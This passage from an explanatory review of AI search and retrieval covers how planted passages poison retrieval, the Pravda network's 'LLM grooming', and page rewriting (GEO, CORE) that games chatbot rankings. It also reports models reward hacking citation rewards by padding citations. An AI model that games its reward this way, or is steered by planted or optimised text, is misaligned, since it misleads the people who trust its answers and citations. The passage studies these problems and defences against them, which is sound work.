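Dahal and Xiong compared an adapted version of keyword voting with two other defences: an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and TrustRAG, which filters the passages and then tries to resolve conflicts between those that remain. The table shows how often, in percent, the defended Llama model still endorsed the planted answer, excluding answers the judge model was unsure about.

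| Defence | HotpotQA, one planted passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be cautious | 66 | 93 | 64 | 91 |
| Keyword voting | 38 | 71 | 23 | 57 |
| TrustRAG | 11–12 | 10–11 | 9 | 3 |

Voting roughly halved the rate on Natural Questions with one planted passage, but made little difference on HotpotQA, probably because its questions need more than one passage. The instruction to be cautious made matters worse, raising endorsement from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, counting all 100 questions in each set. The paper doesn't establish why.

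TrustRAG did best in this comparison, but a common scoring method would have hidden that, because it counts an attack as successful whenever the planted answer appears anywhere in the reply. By that measure, TrustRAG had no effect on HotpotQA with one planted passage, where the planted answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies both with and without the defence. TrustRAG had removed the planted answer from 20 replies and added it to 20 others. The researchers read those 20 new cases and found that 14 mentioned the planted answer only to question or reject it.

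Some defences detect planted passages instead of limiting their influence. One detector, based on the retriever's relevance scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none with five. A planted passage may stand out only when most of the others are normal. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences. Combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

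### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to do this on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites. NewsGuard's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing original content, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder notes that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network published so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the real audience might be chatbots. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

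In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. They repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22% (infoDOCKET, 2025).

The following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study by researchers in Manchester and Bern, reported a much lower rate. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, four used it to support the false claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves.

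The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as false. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Three of the 13 prompts in the later study concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited the network. All 34 citations came from the 320 answers to the other ten prompts, which were narrower. The researchers took five of these from NewsGuard and wrote the other five to match stories found only on Pravda sites.

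They conclude that the cause is data voids (topics on which credible sources have published little), not successful grooming. The evidence for data voids is good, although it rests on only ten narrow prompts and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. The case against grooming is weaker. The researchers expected successful grooming to produce citations on all kinds of topics, but a propagandist may do best by publishing claims that nobody else has covered. They also note that people can create data voids on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, likewise describes data voids as a possible target of hostile states. A shortage of good pages, whether or not anyone planned it, explains why a planted page meets the retrieval condition.

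The difference between the two studies matters little to readers in practice. Both sets of rates apply to people who ask about a specific false story, which few people do, so they don't estimate how often chatbots repeat propaganda in ordinary use.

### Chatbots against search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine, which can return the same propaganda. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard published a comparison of six chatbots and four search engines. They asked each one about 30 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. All six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

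Across the 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false claim about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the claim at all, so some of the remaining quarter weren't failures. It counted a search engine's results as a failure if all the relevant links on the first page supported the claim. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines.

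NPR's rule favours the search engines, because a page of results passes if it has one accurate link, even if the user never opens it. This makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. The chatbots also cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so their advantage seems to come from how they used those sources. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media.

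The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots and failed more often than ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they addressed. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft, but similar queries may still produce bad summaries.

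The debunking rate was much higher than the 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. The two figures don't measure a trend, because the stories, countries and products were different, but chatbots may well have improved. All 30 questions were in English, and chatbots may do worse in languages with less independent news coverage.

### Rewriting pages for AI search

Companies have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing pages so that AI search systems cite or favour them. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term and a way to measure a page's visibility in a generated answer:

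visibility = Σ (words in a sentence citing the page × e^(−position/n)) / total words

The sum covers every sentence that cites the page, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. The exponential gives earlier sentences more weight because people are more likely to read them. When a sentence cites several pages, the researchers divide its word count equally among them. They then scale the scores to total 100% across all cited pages.

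Suppose an answer has three sentences of equal length. The first cites page A, and the other two cite page B. The weights are e^(−1/3) = 0.72, e^(−2/3) = 0.51 and e^(−1) = 0.37. Page A therefore gets 0.72 / 1.60, or 45%, of the visibility, although only a third of the words are in the sentence that cites it.

Aggarwal and colleagues took the top five Google results for each question, had a language model rewrite one of them, and asked GPT-3.5 to answer the question using all five. The table shows the rewritten page's average visibility.

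| Change to the page | Visibility (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7 |
| Use a more authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 |

Adding quotations raised visibility by 41% in relative terms in one test, and from 24.1% to 29.1% on Perplexity. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered visibility in both tests.

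These gains are consistent with Wan and colleagues' finding that adding references did not make passages more convincing. Visibility measures how much of the answer cites the page, which can rise without changing the answer's conclusion.

The main experiment also didn't test whether rewriting a page affects its retrieval, because the rewritten page was always among the five that the model read. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research also assumes the page will be retrieved. A rewrite that makes a page more quotable could also make it less likely to be retrieved.

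### Does it work on live systems?

For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published product pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six versions of the same product, with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One version kept its original description and reviews, and the other five had text rewritten by different GEO methods. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to read the pages and rank the six versions.

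A method called CORE revises text according to how a model ranks it. Its version came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The next-best version was 56 to 66 percentage points behind, so the other methods, including adding statistics, which had worked in 2023, were far less successful. Any two of the chatbots picked the same winner for only 49–66% of brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the descriptions and reviews as plain text, chose the original most often and gave CORE's version the worst average rank.

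The test probably overstates what a real company could gain. The researchers had adjusted some of CORE's text using ChatGPT's own rankings of these products, so its results on Gemini and Grok are better evidence. CORE's success on ChatGPT also varied with the order of the links, from 73.8% in one order to 93.8% in the reverse. The chatbots received the pages' addresses, so the test doesn't show that they would have found the pages on their own. An invented brand also has no independent reviews, while a chatbot recommending a real product can usually read some.

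### Good writing or distortion?

Much of GEO consists of changes an editor would ask for anyway, such as clear prose, named sources and figures in place of vague claims. These help readers, and a system that favours pages with them gives publishers a reason to make the changes. Aggarwal and colleagues also argue that GEO helps small sites, which can't attract the incoming links that search engines reward. When they added citations to every page in their test, the fifth-ranked page gained 115% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30%. Visibility always adds up to 100%, so any gain for one page is a loss for others, and the shift is a benefit only if the lower-ranked pages deserve more attention.

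The objection is that a model can favor text that appears to contain evidence without checking it. One rewrite in the 2023 paper added that robots had seen "a staggering 70% increase" in involvement in the last decade. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%, but the example gives no source for the 70% figure. Kong and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing the numbers in each rewritten description with the product's specifications. Their verifier flagged 86 of 400 descriptions, including all 80 produced by the method for adding statistics. It agreed with human reviewers on all 50 descriptions sampled, so most of the flags are probably correct.

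CORE's success is a different kind of distortion. The six versions described the same product, so apart from trivial price differences, a shopper had no reason to prefer one. A ranking that consistently favours one version reflects the text rather than the product.

The two arguments are mostly about different practices. Adding a real source or a correct figure improves the page for people as well as models. Inventing a statistic to win a citation works the same way as corpus poisoning, but the goal is a sale rather than a political effect. A retrieval system that can't distinguish real evidence from invented evidence will favor pages with either, and inventing a number takes less work than finding one.

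### When the retriever prefers machine-written text

Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural retrievers tend to rank passages written by language models above human-written passages with much the same meaning. This tendency, which they called source bias, could give machine-written pages an advantage even when they contain nothing new.

*Perplexity Trap* (2025) offers a causal explanation. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Models choose likely words when they write, so their text has low perplexity. The researchers had a language model rewrite passages at different levels of randomness and compared each version's perplexity with the relevance score a retriever gave it. They concluded that retrievers overrate low-perplexity text, treating predictable wording as a sign of relevance.

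Later experiments challenge both the finding and the explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the bias depends on what a retriever was trained on. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection built from Bing queries, consistently produced a preference for machine-written text. Training on a set of Google queries shifted the preference towards human-written text, and training on scientific claims had no consistent effect. Perplexity didn't predict which passages the retrievers preferred.

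*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests how training could have this effect. If the passages labelled as relevant share superficial features with machine-written text, a retriever can learn to favour those features instead of relevance. This explanation fits the differences between training sets better than perplexity does. It also means that developers may be able to reduce the bias by choosing other training data. But MS MARCO is so widely used for training that many existing retrievers probably have the bias.

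These experiments concern research retrievers, and Google doesn't disclose enough about its own retriever to apply the results directly. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, examined which pages Google's AI Overviews cite for searches on topics that can affect people's health, finances or safety. The overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even among pages with the same search rank.

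Most of that difference came from cited pages that weren't among the search results the researchers had retrieved, so a bias in the ordinary ranking can't be the whole explanation. The audit was observational, so it doesn't show that overviews cite these pages because a machine wrote them. Overviews might cite them because they are newer or answer common questions more directly. Researchers also have to infer from a page's text whether a machine wrote it, and they will sometimes be wrong.

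A machine-written page may be poor evidence for a claim, even if the page is accurate. If its publisher generated it from a model's parametric memory, another model that retrieves the page gets something close to what it might have recalled anyway, plus a link to cite. Several such pages can also repeat the same mistake because similar models wrote them.

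## When should a model search, and does that keep its facts current?

A search can correct an answer that a model would have got wrong from memory. It can also bring in a distractor or a planted page that makes a right answer wrong, and it always takes time and money. A system should therefore search only when the expected gain in accuracy is worth that time and money. But it has to estimate this gain before seeing any pages, and the usual estimates are least reliable for facts that have changed since training.

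### When is a search worth its cost?

Let m be the probability that the model is right from memory, f the probability that a search fixes a wrong answer, and b the probability that it breaks a right one. Let c be the cost of the search as a fraction of what a correct answer is worth. Searching pays when:

(1 − m) × f − m × b > c

The table applies this to two questions, using invented probabilities and a cost of 0.02.

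| Question | m | f | b | Expected gain | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What city is the Eiffel Tower in? | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 − 0.010 = −0.001 | no |
| What does a ticket to the top cost? | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.560 − 0.015 = 0.545 | yes |

If searching took no time or money, it would be worthwhile whenever m was below f / (f + b), which is 0.94 for the ticket question. The time and money matter less when a mistake, such as giving a voter the wrong deadline, would be serious.

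*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and gave GPT-3, an older model, one retrieved paragraph for each. Retrieval fixed the answers to 17% of the questions and broke the answers to 10%, so accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. In other words, it fixed 26% of the answers GPT-3 had wrong (f = 0.26) and broke 29% of those it had right (b = 0.29). If both rates were the same for every question, searching would have improved expected accuracy only when GPT-3 had less than a 47% chance of being right from memory. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases that retrieval fixed but only 14% of those it broke, so a better retriever would make searching worthwhile more often.

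### How a system can decide

The simplest method estimates m from the subject's popularity. In the PopQA experiments, the system searched only when the subject's Wikipedia page had fewer monthly views than a threshold set separately for each type of question. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. The method also halved the cost of using GPT-3.

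The rule of searching only for less popular subjects works less well elsewhere. *When to Retrieve* (2024) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the best threshold was so high that the system searched for 99.86% of the questions. Ordinary questions also lack PopQA's popularity scores. Popularity affects newer models differently. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall (the share of the reference facts it produced) rose from 34% for the least popular subjects to 47% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2 both figures rose with popularity, and for Llama 4 Scout neither changed much. A popularity threshold tuned for one model may therefore work badly for another.

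A system can instead use the model's confidence as it writes to decide when to search. In FLARE, a method introduced by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, the model drafts its next sentence without any documents. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise it searches, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. The system never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1.

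The draft can serve as the search query, but a mistaken draft may retrieve misleading pages. If the model writes "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" (he attended the University of Delaware), FLARE can remove the doubtful name from the query or search for "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" instead. On four tasks with long answers, FLARE did as well as or better than systems that searched once or at fixed points. Its main weakness is that it searches only when the model gives a word low probability, which indicates a gap in the model's knowledge but not an outdated fact. A model trained on thousands of mentions of "Prime Minister Keir Starmer" may still give the name high probability after he has left office, so FLARE would not search.

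*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to signal when it needs a search by adding special tokens to its vocabulary, with meanings such as "search now", "this passage is relevant" and "this passage fully supports the sentence". GPT-4 labelled thousands of examples, a smaller model learned to reproduce the labels, and that model then inserted the tokens throughout the training text. The main model learned to predict them like any other token. In use, the system searches if the "search now" token is probable enough, and an operator can lower the threshold for factual work or raise it for creative writing. The model then writes one continuation for each retrieved passage, and the system ranks the continuations partly by the relevance and support tokens.

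Self-RAG was trained on GPT-4's labels for whether web documents would help with a request. The labels did not depend on whether Self-RAG could already answer correctly, so it learned which kinds of request usually need documents. This probably causes some unnecessary searches, but it could help with changing facts, because a question about the current prime minister needs a search however confident the model is.

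Search-R1, one of the open models from 2025 that learned to search by reinforcement learning, was trained without labels for when to search. It was rewarded when its final answer matched the reference, so it learned by trial and error when searching helps. But a reward for correct answers alone favours any search that improves accuracy, even from 95% to 96%. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward for each search would remove the incentive to search for such small gains, though too large a penalty would teach the model to skip searches it needs. Rewarding only matches with a reference answer also gives the model no incentive to say that a question has no answer.

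### Searching too much and too little

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 1,200 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of these were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others lacked an essential detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). A model passed on a question with no definite answer if it declined to answer, expressed doubt or asked for clarification.

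When the models could search Wikipedia, their accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they handled correctly fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative, not percentage points.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for most of the fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.6 points. For those eight, searching would increase the total number of correct responses as long as more than about one question in six had an answer. Searching does reduce accuracy on unanswerable questions, but this is a weak argument against searching in general.

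The evidence on wasted effort is stronger. Xie and colleagues calculated:

cost per correct response = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

Search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765. When o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could make up to 19 searches, the first search raised accuracy substantially and the gains stopped at about seven, but the cost kept rising. Setting the same model to reason for longer nearly tripled the cost, from 517 to 1,492, but raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

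Models may keep searching partly because few pages state that something is unknown. Models handled unanswerable questions correctly 89–99% of the time when all the relevant evidence they retrieved indicated that there was no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when all of it seemed to support one. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer. Telling six of the models that they could decline raised correct handling from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut the cost by about a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Those gains justify adding the instruction, though most of these models now have successors.

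Under-searching is harder to measure, because an answer from memory may be right anyway. The o4-mini results show that stopping after one search would have lowered accuracy somewhat. Under-searching also can't explain every outdated answer, since GPT-5.6 Luna always searched in Walters and colleagues' main test.

### Why a model may not know that a fact has changed

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no documents. In early 2024, ABC News' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* quoted Anthropic as saying its model was "not trained frequently enough to provide real-time information about specific elections". Training more often shortens the delay before new information reaches a model but can't remove it.

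The weights also don't record which facts are still true. If the training text calls Starmer prime minister and ends before he resigns, nothing in it indicates that the claim is out of date. The model can also miss a change that happened shortly before the cutoff, because few training documents report it. Unless the prompt includes today's date, the model can't work out how old its information is.

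A model can recognise that a question is about something that changes. FreshQA, a test set that Vu, Iyyer and colleagues built in 2023, sorts questions into four classes. The answer to a never-changing question almost never changes, a slow-changing answer typically changes over several years, and a fast-changing answer typically changes within a year. The fourth class contains questions with a false premise. These classes suggest that a model should search for anything slow-changing or fast-changing, such as benefit rates or who holds a public office, even when it is confident.

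A search may still return an old page, which often differs from the current one by a single number. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (September 2026) reports that Stirling Council's website had said asylum seekers in catered accommodation receive £8.86 a week, although the rate had become £9.95 in June 2025. A system that prioritised official sources could have ranked this page above a correct one from an unknown site.

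Ordinary accuracy tests can hide the effect of outdated sources. When Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%, presumably because few of the answers had changed. An old copy reduced accuracy far more in Lewis and colleagues' test on political leaders, where every answer had changed.

### The same 22 questions every day

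A Full Fact benchmark tests whether commercial chatbots keep up with such changes. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers ten weeks in which the charity asked the chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Its staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria, including whether they were current and consistent from day to day. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports that the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of the errors.

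Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the old £8.86 asylum payment, and Gemini and Claude sometimes presented it as the current rate.

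These two errors may have different causes. The prime minister had changed only weeks earlier, so DeepSeek could easily have answered from memory without searching. The asylum rate had changed more than a year earlier, so even some training data may have included the new figure, and a search could have found either the old figure or the new one. Nothing links the Stirling page to the chatbots' answers, but the old figure was still on that official website during the test.

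Answers also varied from day to day. On some days, several chatbots correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days, they said 2022. A one-off audit could have recorded either answer, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between chatbots in such audits.

Current data didn't guarantee a correct answer either. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. Full Fact found that Gemini had subtracted July's arrivals (2,316) from the total up to 1 August (14,526), so its figure wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini must have retrieved the two numbers it used, since they were only days old, but it went wrong by calculating the half-year figure instead of looking up the official one.

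Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, wants chatbots to check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. The trade-off favours searching, since looking up a benefit rate takes little effort and a wrong figure can mislead someone about what they are entitled to. Some evidence suggests that searching also spreads corrections quickly. In an earlier trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, and some chatbots gave corrected answers within days of Full Fact publishing its articles, often citing them.

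### Voting deadlines

Election rules are worth looking up because they differ between places and their dates change with each election. KJZZ's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports an ongoing study for Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit. The researchers asked seven products voters' questions: Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how, when or where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

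The 13.9% includes other mistakes as well as outdated information. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a separate study by Forum AI, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. The real deadline was a week earlier. Since 3 November is election day, the model may have confused the two dates instead of using an old one.

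The IFPG researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its testing through an API, which lets a program send questions to the model directly, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. Using an API may also affect how current the answers are, because a chat app may add web search and today's date, while a researcher using an API may have to add them.

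IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those from the website and found them comparable. That answers the objection if the comparison was sound, but IFPG describes it as an internal study, so it is hard for outsiders to check. The objection also affects Claude's ranking more than the overall finding. If each product answered the same number of voting questions, leaving out Claude would lower the 13.9% to about 11%.

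## How do models produce citations?

A model predicts a sentence and its citation separately, so it can cite the wrong passage, or none, even when the right one is in its prompt. Systems produce citations in three main ways, which differ in when they pick the source.

### Three designs, one sentence

The sentence "Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out" and the three passages from earlier illustrate the difference. Passage A gives George Harrison's birth date, B the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, and C his role as the Beatles' lead guitarist.

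In the first design, the model cites while it writes. The prompt contains all three numbered passages, and the model writes the sentence and then predicts the markers for A and B like any other tokens. This takes only one run, but nothing forces the marker to match the passage that supplied the information. A marker such as "[2]" also carries little information about the passage it stands for. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced each marker's vector with the average of the vectors for the words in its passage. They report citation quality 5.8% higher on average than the best earlier method.

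In the second design, the model first selects quotations, such as "born in February 1943" from A and "released in November 1968" from B, and then writes its answer from them. This leaves less irrelevant text to draw on by mistake. The model can still subtract the dates incorrectly or add something from parametric memory.

In the third design, the model writes first and the system then searches for support. Suppose the model writes that George Harrison was 24. RARR, a system that Luyu Gao and others introduced in 2022, turns the draft into search queries such as "When was George Harrison born?", retrieves pages and checks whether they agree with the draft. It edits the draft where they disagree, here changing 24 to 25, and attaches the pages. RARR works on text from any model.

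Wallat and colleagues object that such a citation can't show where an answer came from. This applies if the draft already said 25, but not if RARR corrected the sentence, because the correction came from the page.

### Learning to cite from people and from other models

OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite learned from human preferences. WebGPT collected quotations while browsing and then wrote its answer from them. People compared pairs of answers along with their quotations, and a second model learned to predict which they would prefer. WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

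GopherCite's raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. Its answers met both criteria for 80% of a set of factual Google queries and 67% of a set of "how" and "why" questions. When it declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident, the rates rose to 90% and 80%. Both models are long out of date, but a weakness in their training also applies to newer systems. Raters mostly judge the evidence the model selected, so they may not notice that it left out a page that contradicted the answer.

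LongCite (2024) used synthetic data to train models to cite. A commercial model, GLM-4, answered questions about long documents and gave the numbers of the sentences that supported each statement. Smaller models then learned to imitate these examples. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results on LongCite's benchmark, where GPT-4o judges the citations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompted with an example had a citation F1 (which combines recall and precision) of 19.7, while LongCite's version of that model reached 72.0. GPT-4o itself scored 65.6. Learning to cite didn't make the answers worse, as they scored 69.6 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a model trained on the same answers without citations.

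### Rewarding a citation by deleting the text it cites

SelfCite needs neither human raters nor a stronger model to judge citations. It checks what happens to the probability of a sentence when the model loses the cited text, and when the model has only the cited text:

reward = log p(sentence | cited text only) − log p(sentence | everything except the cited text)

This score is the sum of two others. The first is the drop in log probability when the system deletes the cited text, which shows whether the citation is necessary. The second is the change in log probability when the system keeps only the cited text, which shows whether the citation is sufficient. The log probability given the full context appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels.

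In this invented example, the model writes the Harrison sentence with probability 0.95 when its context includes both passages A and B, 0.12 when it includes only one of them, and 0.05 when it includes neither. Including passage C doesn't change these probabilities.

- Citing A and B earns log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
- Citing only A earns log(0.12/0.12) = 0, because the sentence is equally unlikely with A alone and with A missing.
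- Citing A, B and C earns log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

Chuang and colleagues started from their own copy of the LongCite model, which scored 73.8 when GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement. Sampling ten citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the score to 77.5. Training the model to prefer high-reward citations gave 77.9 without the extra sampling, and doing both gave 79.1. The reward measures how much the cited text influences the model, not whether it supports the statement, so the improvement suggests that the text a model relies on often also supports what it writes.

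The reward is less informative for facts the model already knows. If the model would write a sentence with probability 0.9 without any passages, deleting the supporting passage barely changes the sentence's probability, so a good citation gets only slightly more reward than a bad one.

### What models exploit in a citation reward

The third line of the example shows a bigger problem. A model can pad its citations with useless passages like C without losing any reward. If the extra text makes the sentence even slightly more probable, padding increases the reward.

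Chuang and colleagues found this shortcut in training. The citations with the highest rewards tended to be slightly longer, and a model trained on them learned to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, the researchers used what they call length balancing. They added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations among the rejected examples, so that length no longer distinguished preferred citations from rejected ones. The table shows the results on HotpotQA.

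| Model | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SelfCite training | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, length balancing | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| No length balancing | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 8,000 examples | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Without length balancing, training made the citations worse than before. Training on four times as many examples also removed nearly all of the gain.

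In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of exploitation exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role. Because the rules were computer programs, the researchers could calculate which features had decided each case. One version of the reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. By the end of training, the model scored 0.940 on that reward, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when three had decided the case. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

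Rewarding only the correct decision did not improve the model's reasons. The model almost always decided correctly from the start, so 137 of 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from. The sufficiency reward did some damage in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied and three of the results could be noise. These models cited features of a decision rather than documents, so the numbers don't apply to search systems, but the same incentive exists there because a list of documents can also be sufficient while including unnecessary ones.

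Other work tries to remove that incentive. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward comes partly from a judge model. The judge rewards coverage and penalizes irrelevant citations, to stop the agent from citing every document it retrieved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a question into steps and rewards an agent for citing correct support for each step and linking the steps to its answer. The paper reports better results with this method than with rewarding only the final answer.

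*ATTRICITE* (2026) has a model choose one paper for a passage from a published article, so the model can't pad its answer with extra citations. The model earns a reward only if it picks the paper that the human author cited. *ATTRICITE* treats this match as a proxy for good attribution, but the proxy is imperfect because the model earns nothing for picking another paper that supports the passage equally well.

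### Estimating which passages influenced a sentence

ContextCite ignores the citations a model writes and estimates which parts of the prompt influenced a sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of passages and record how probable the original sentence is each time. They convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a linear model:

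predicted log-odds = base + the weights of the passages left in

A passage's weight estimates its influence. Fitting the invented Harrison probabilities for all eight combinations of the three passages gives a base of −3.9 and weights of 2.9 for A, 2.9 for B and 0 for C.

| Passages left in (with or without C) | Probability of the sentence | Log-odds | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
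| A or B alone | 0.12 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.9 | −3.9 |

The weights correctly show that A and B are the influential passages and C is irrelevant. Each prediction is off by about 1 because A and B are useful mainly together, and a linear model can only add their separate effects.

A real prompt may contain a hundred sentences, too many to test every combination. Usually only a few matter, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a fitting method that pushes small weights to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences. Random removal also works when two passages state the same fact. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, but some random removals delete both.

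With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods on three datasets and two small models. One of those methods, based on the model's attention, worked almost as well for Llama 3 but poorly for Phi-3. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a follow-up that learns to estimate influence from attention. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

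A passage can influence a sentence without supporting it. If a model misreads the release date in B and writes that Harrison was 26, no passage supports the sentence, but ContextCite should still point to B. ContextCite is therefore more useful for finding the cause of an error than for giving readers a source to trust.

### Does a citation show what the answer rests on?

The planted-phrase test by Wallat and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that it often doesn't. The rate was 57% for relevant but uncited passages and 55% for passages that Command R+ had already cited for a different statement. The paper's abstract presents the 57% as a share of citations, but it applies only to one kind of planted passage, and the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful remains unknown. The test also assumes that adding a few words doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and the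 researchers note that checking this would require looking inside the model.

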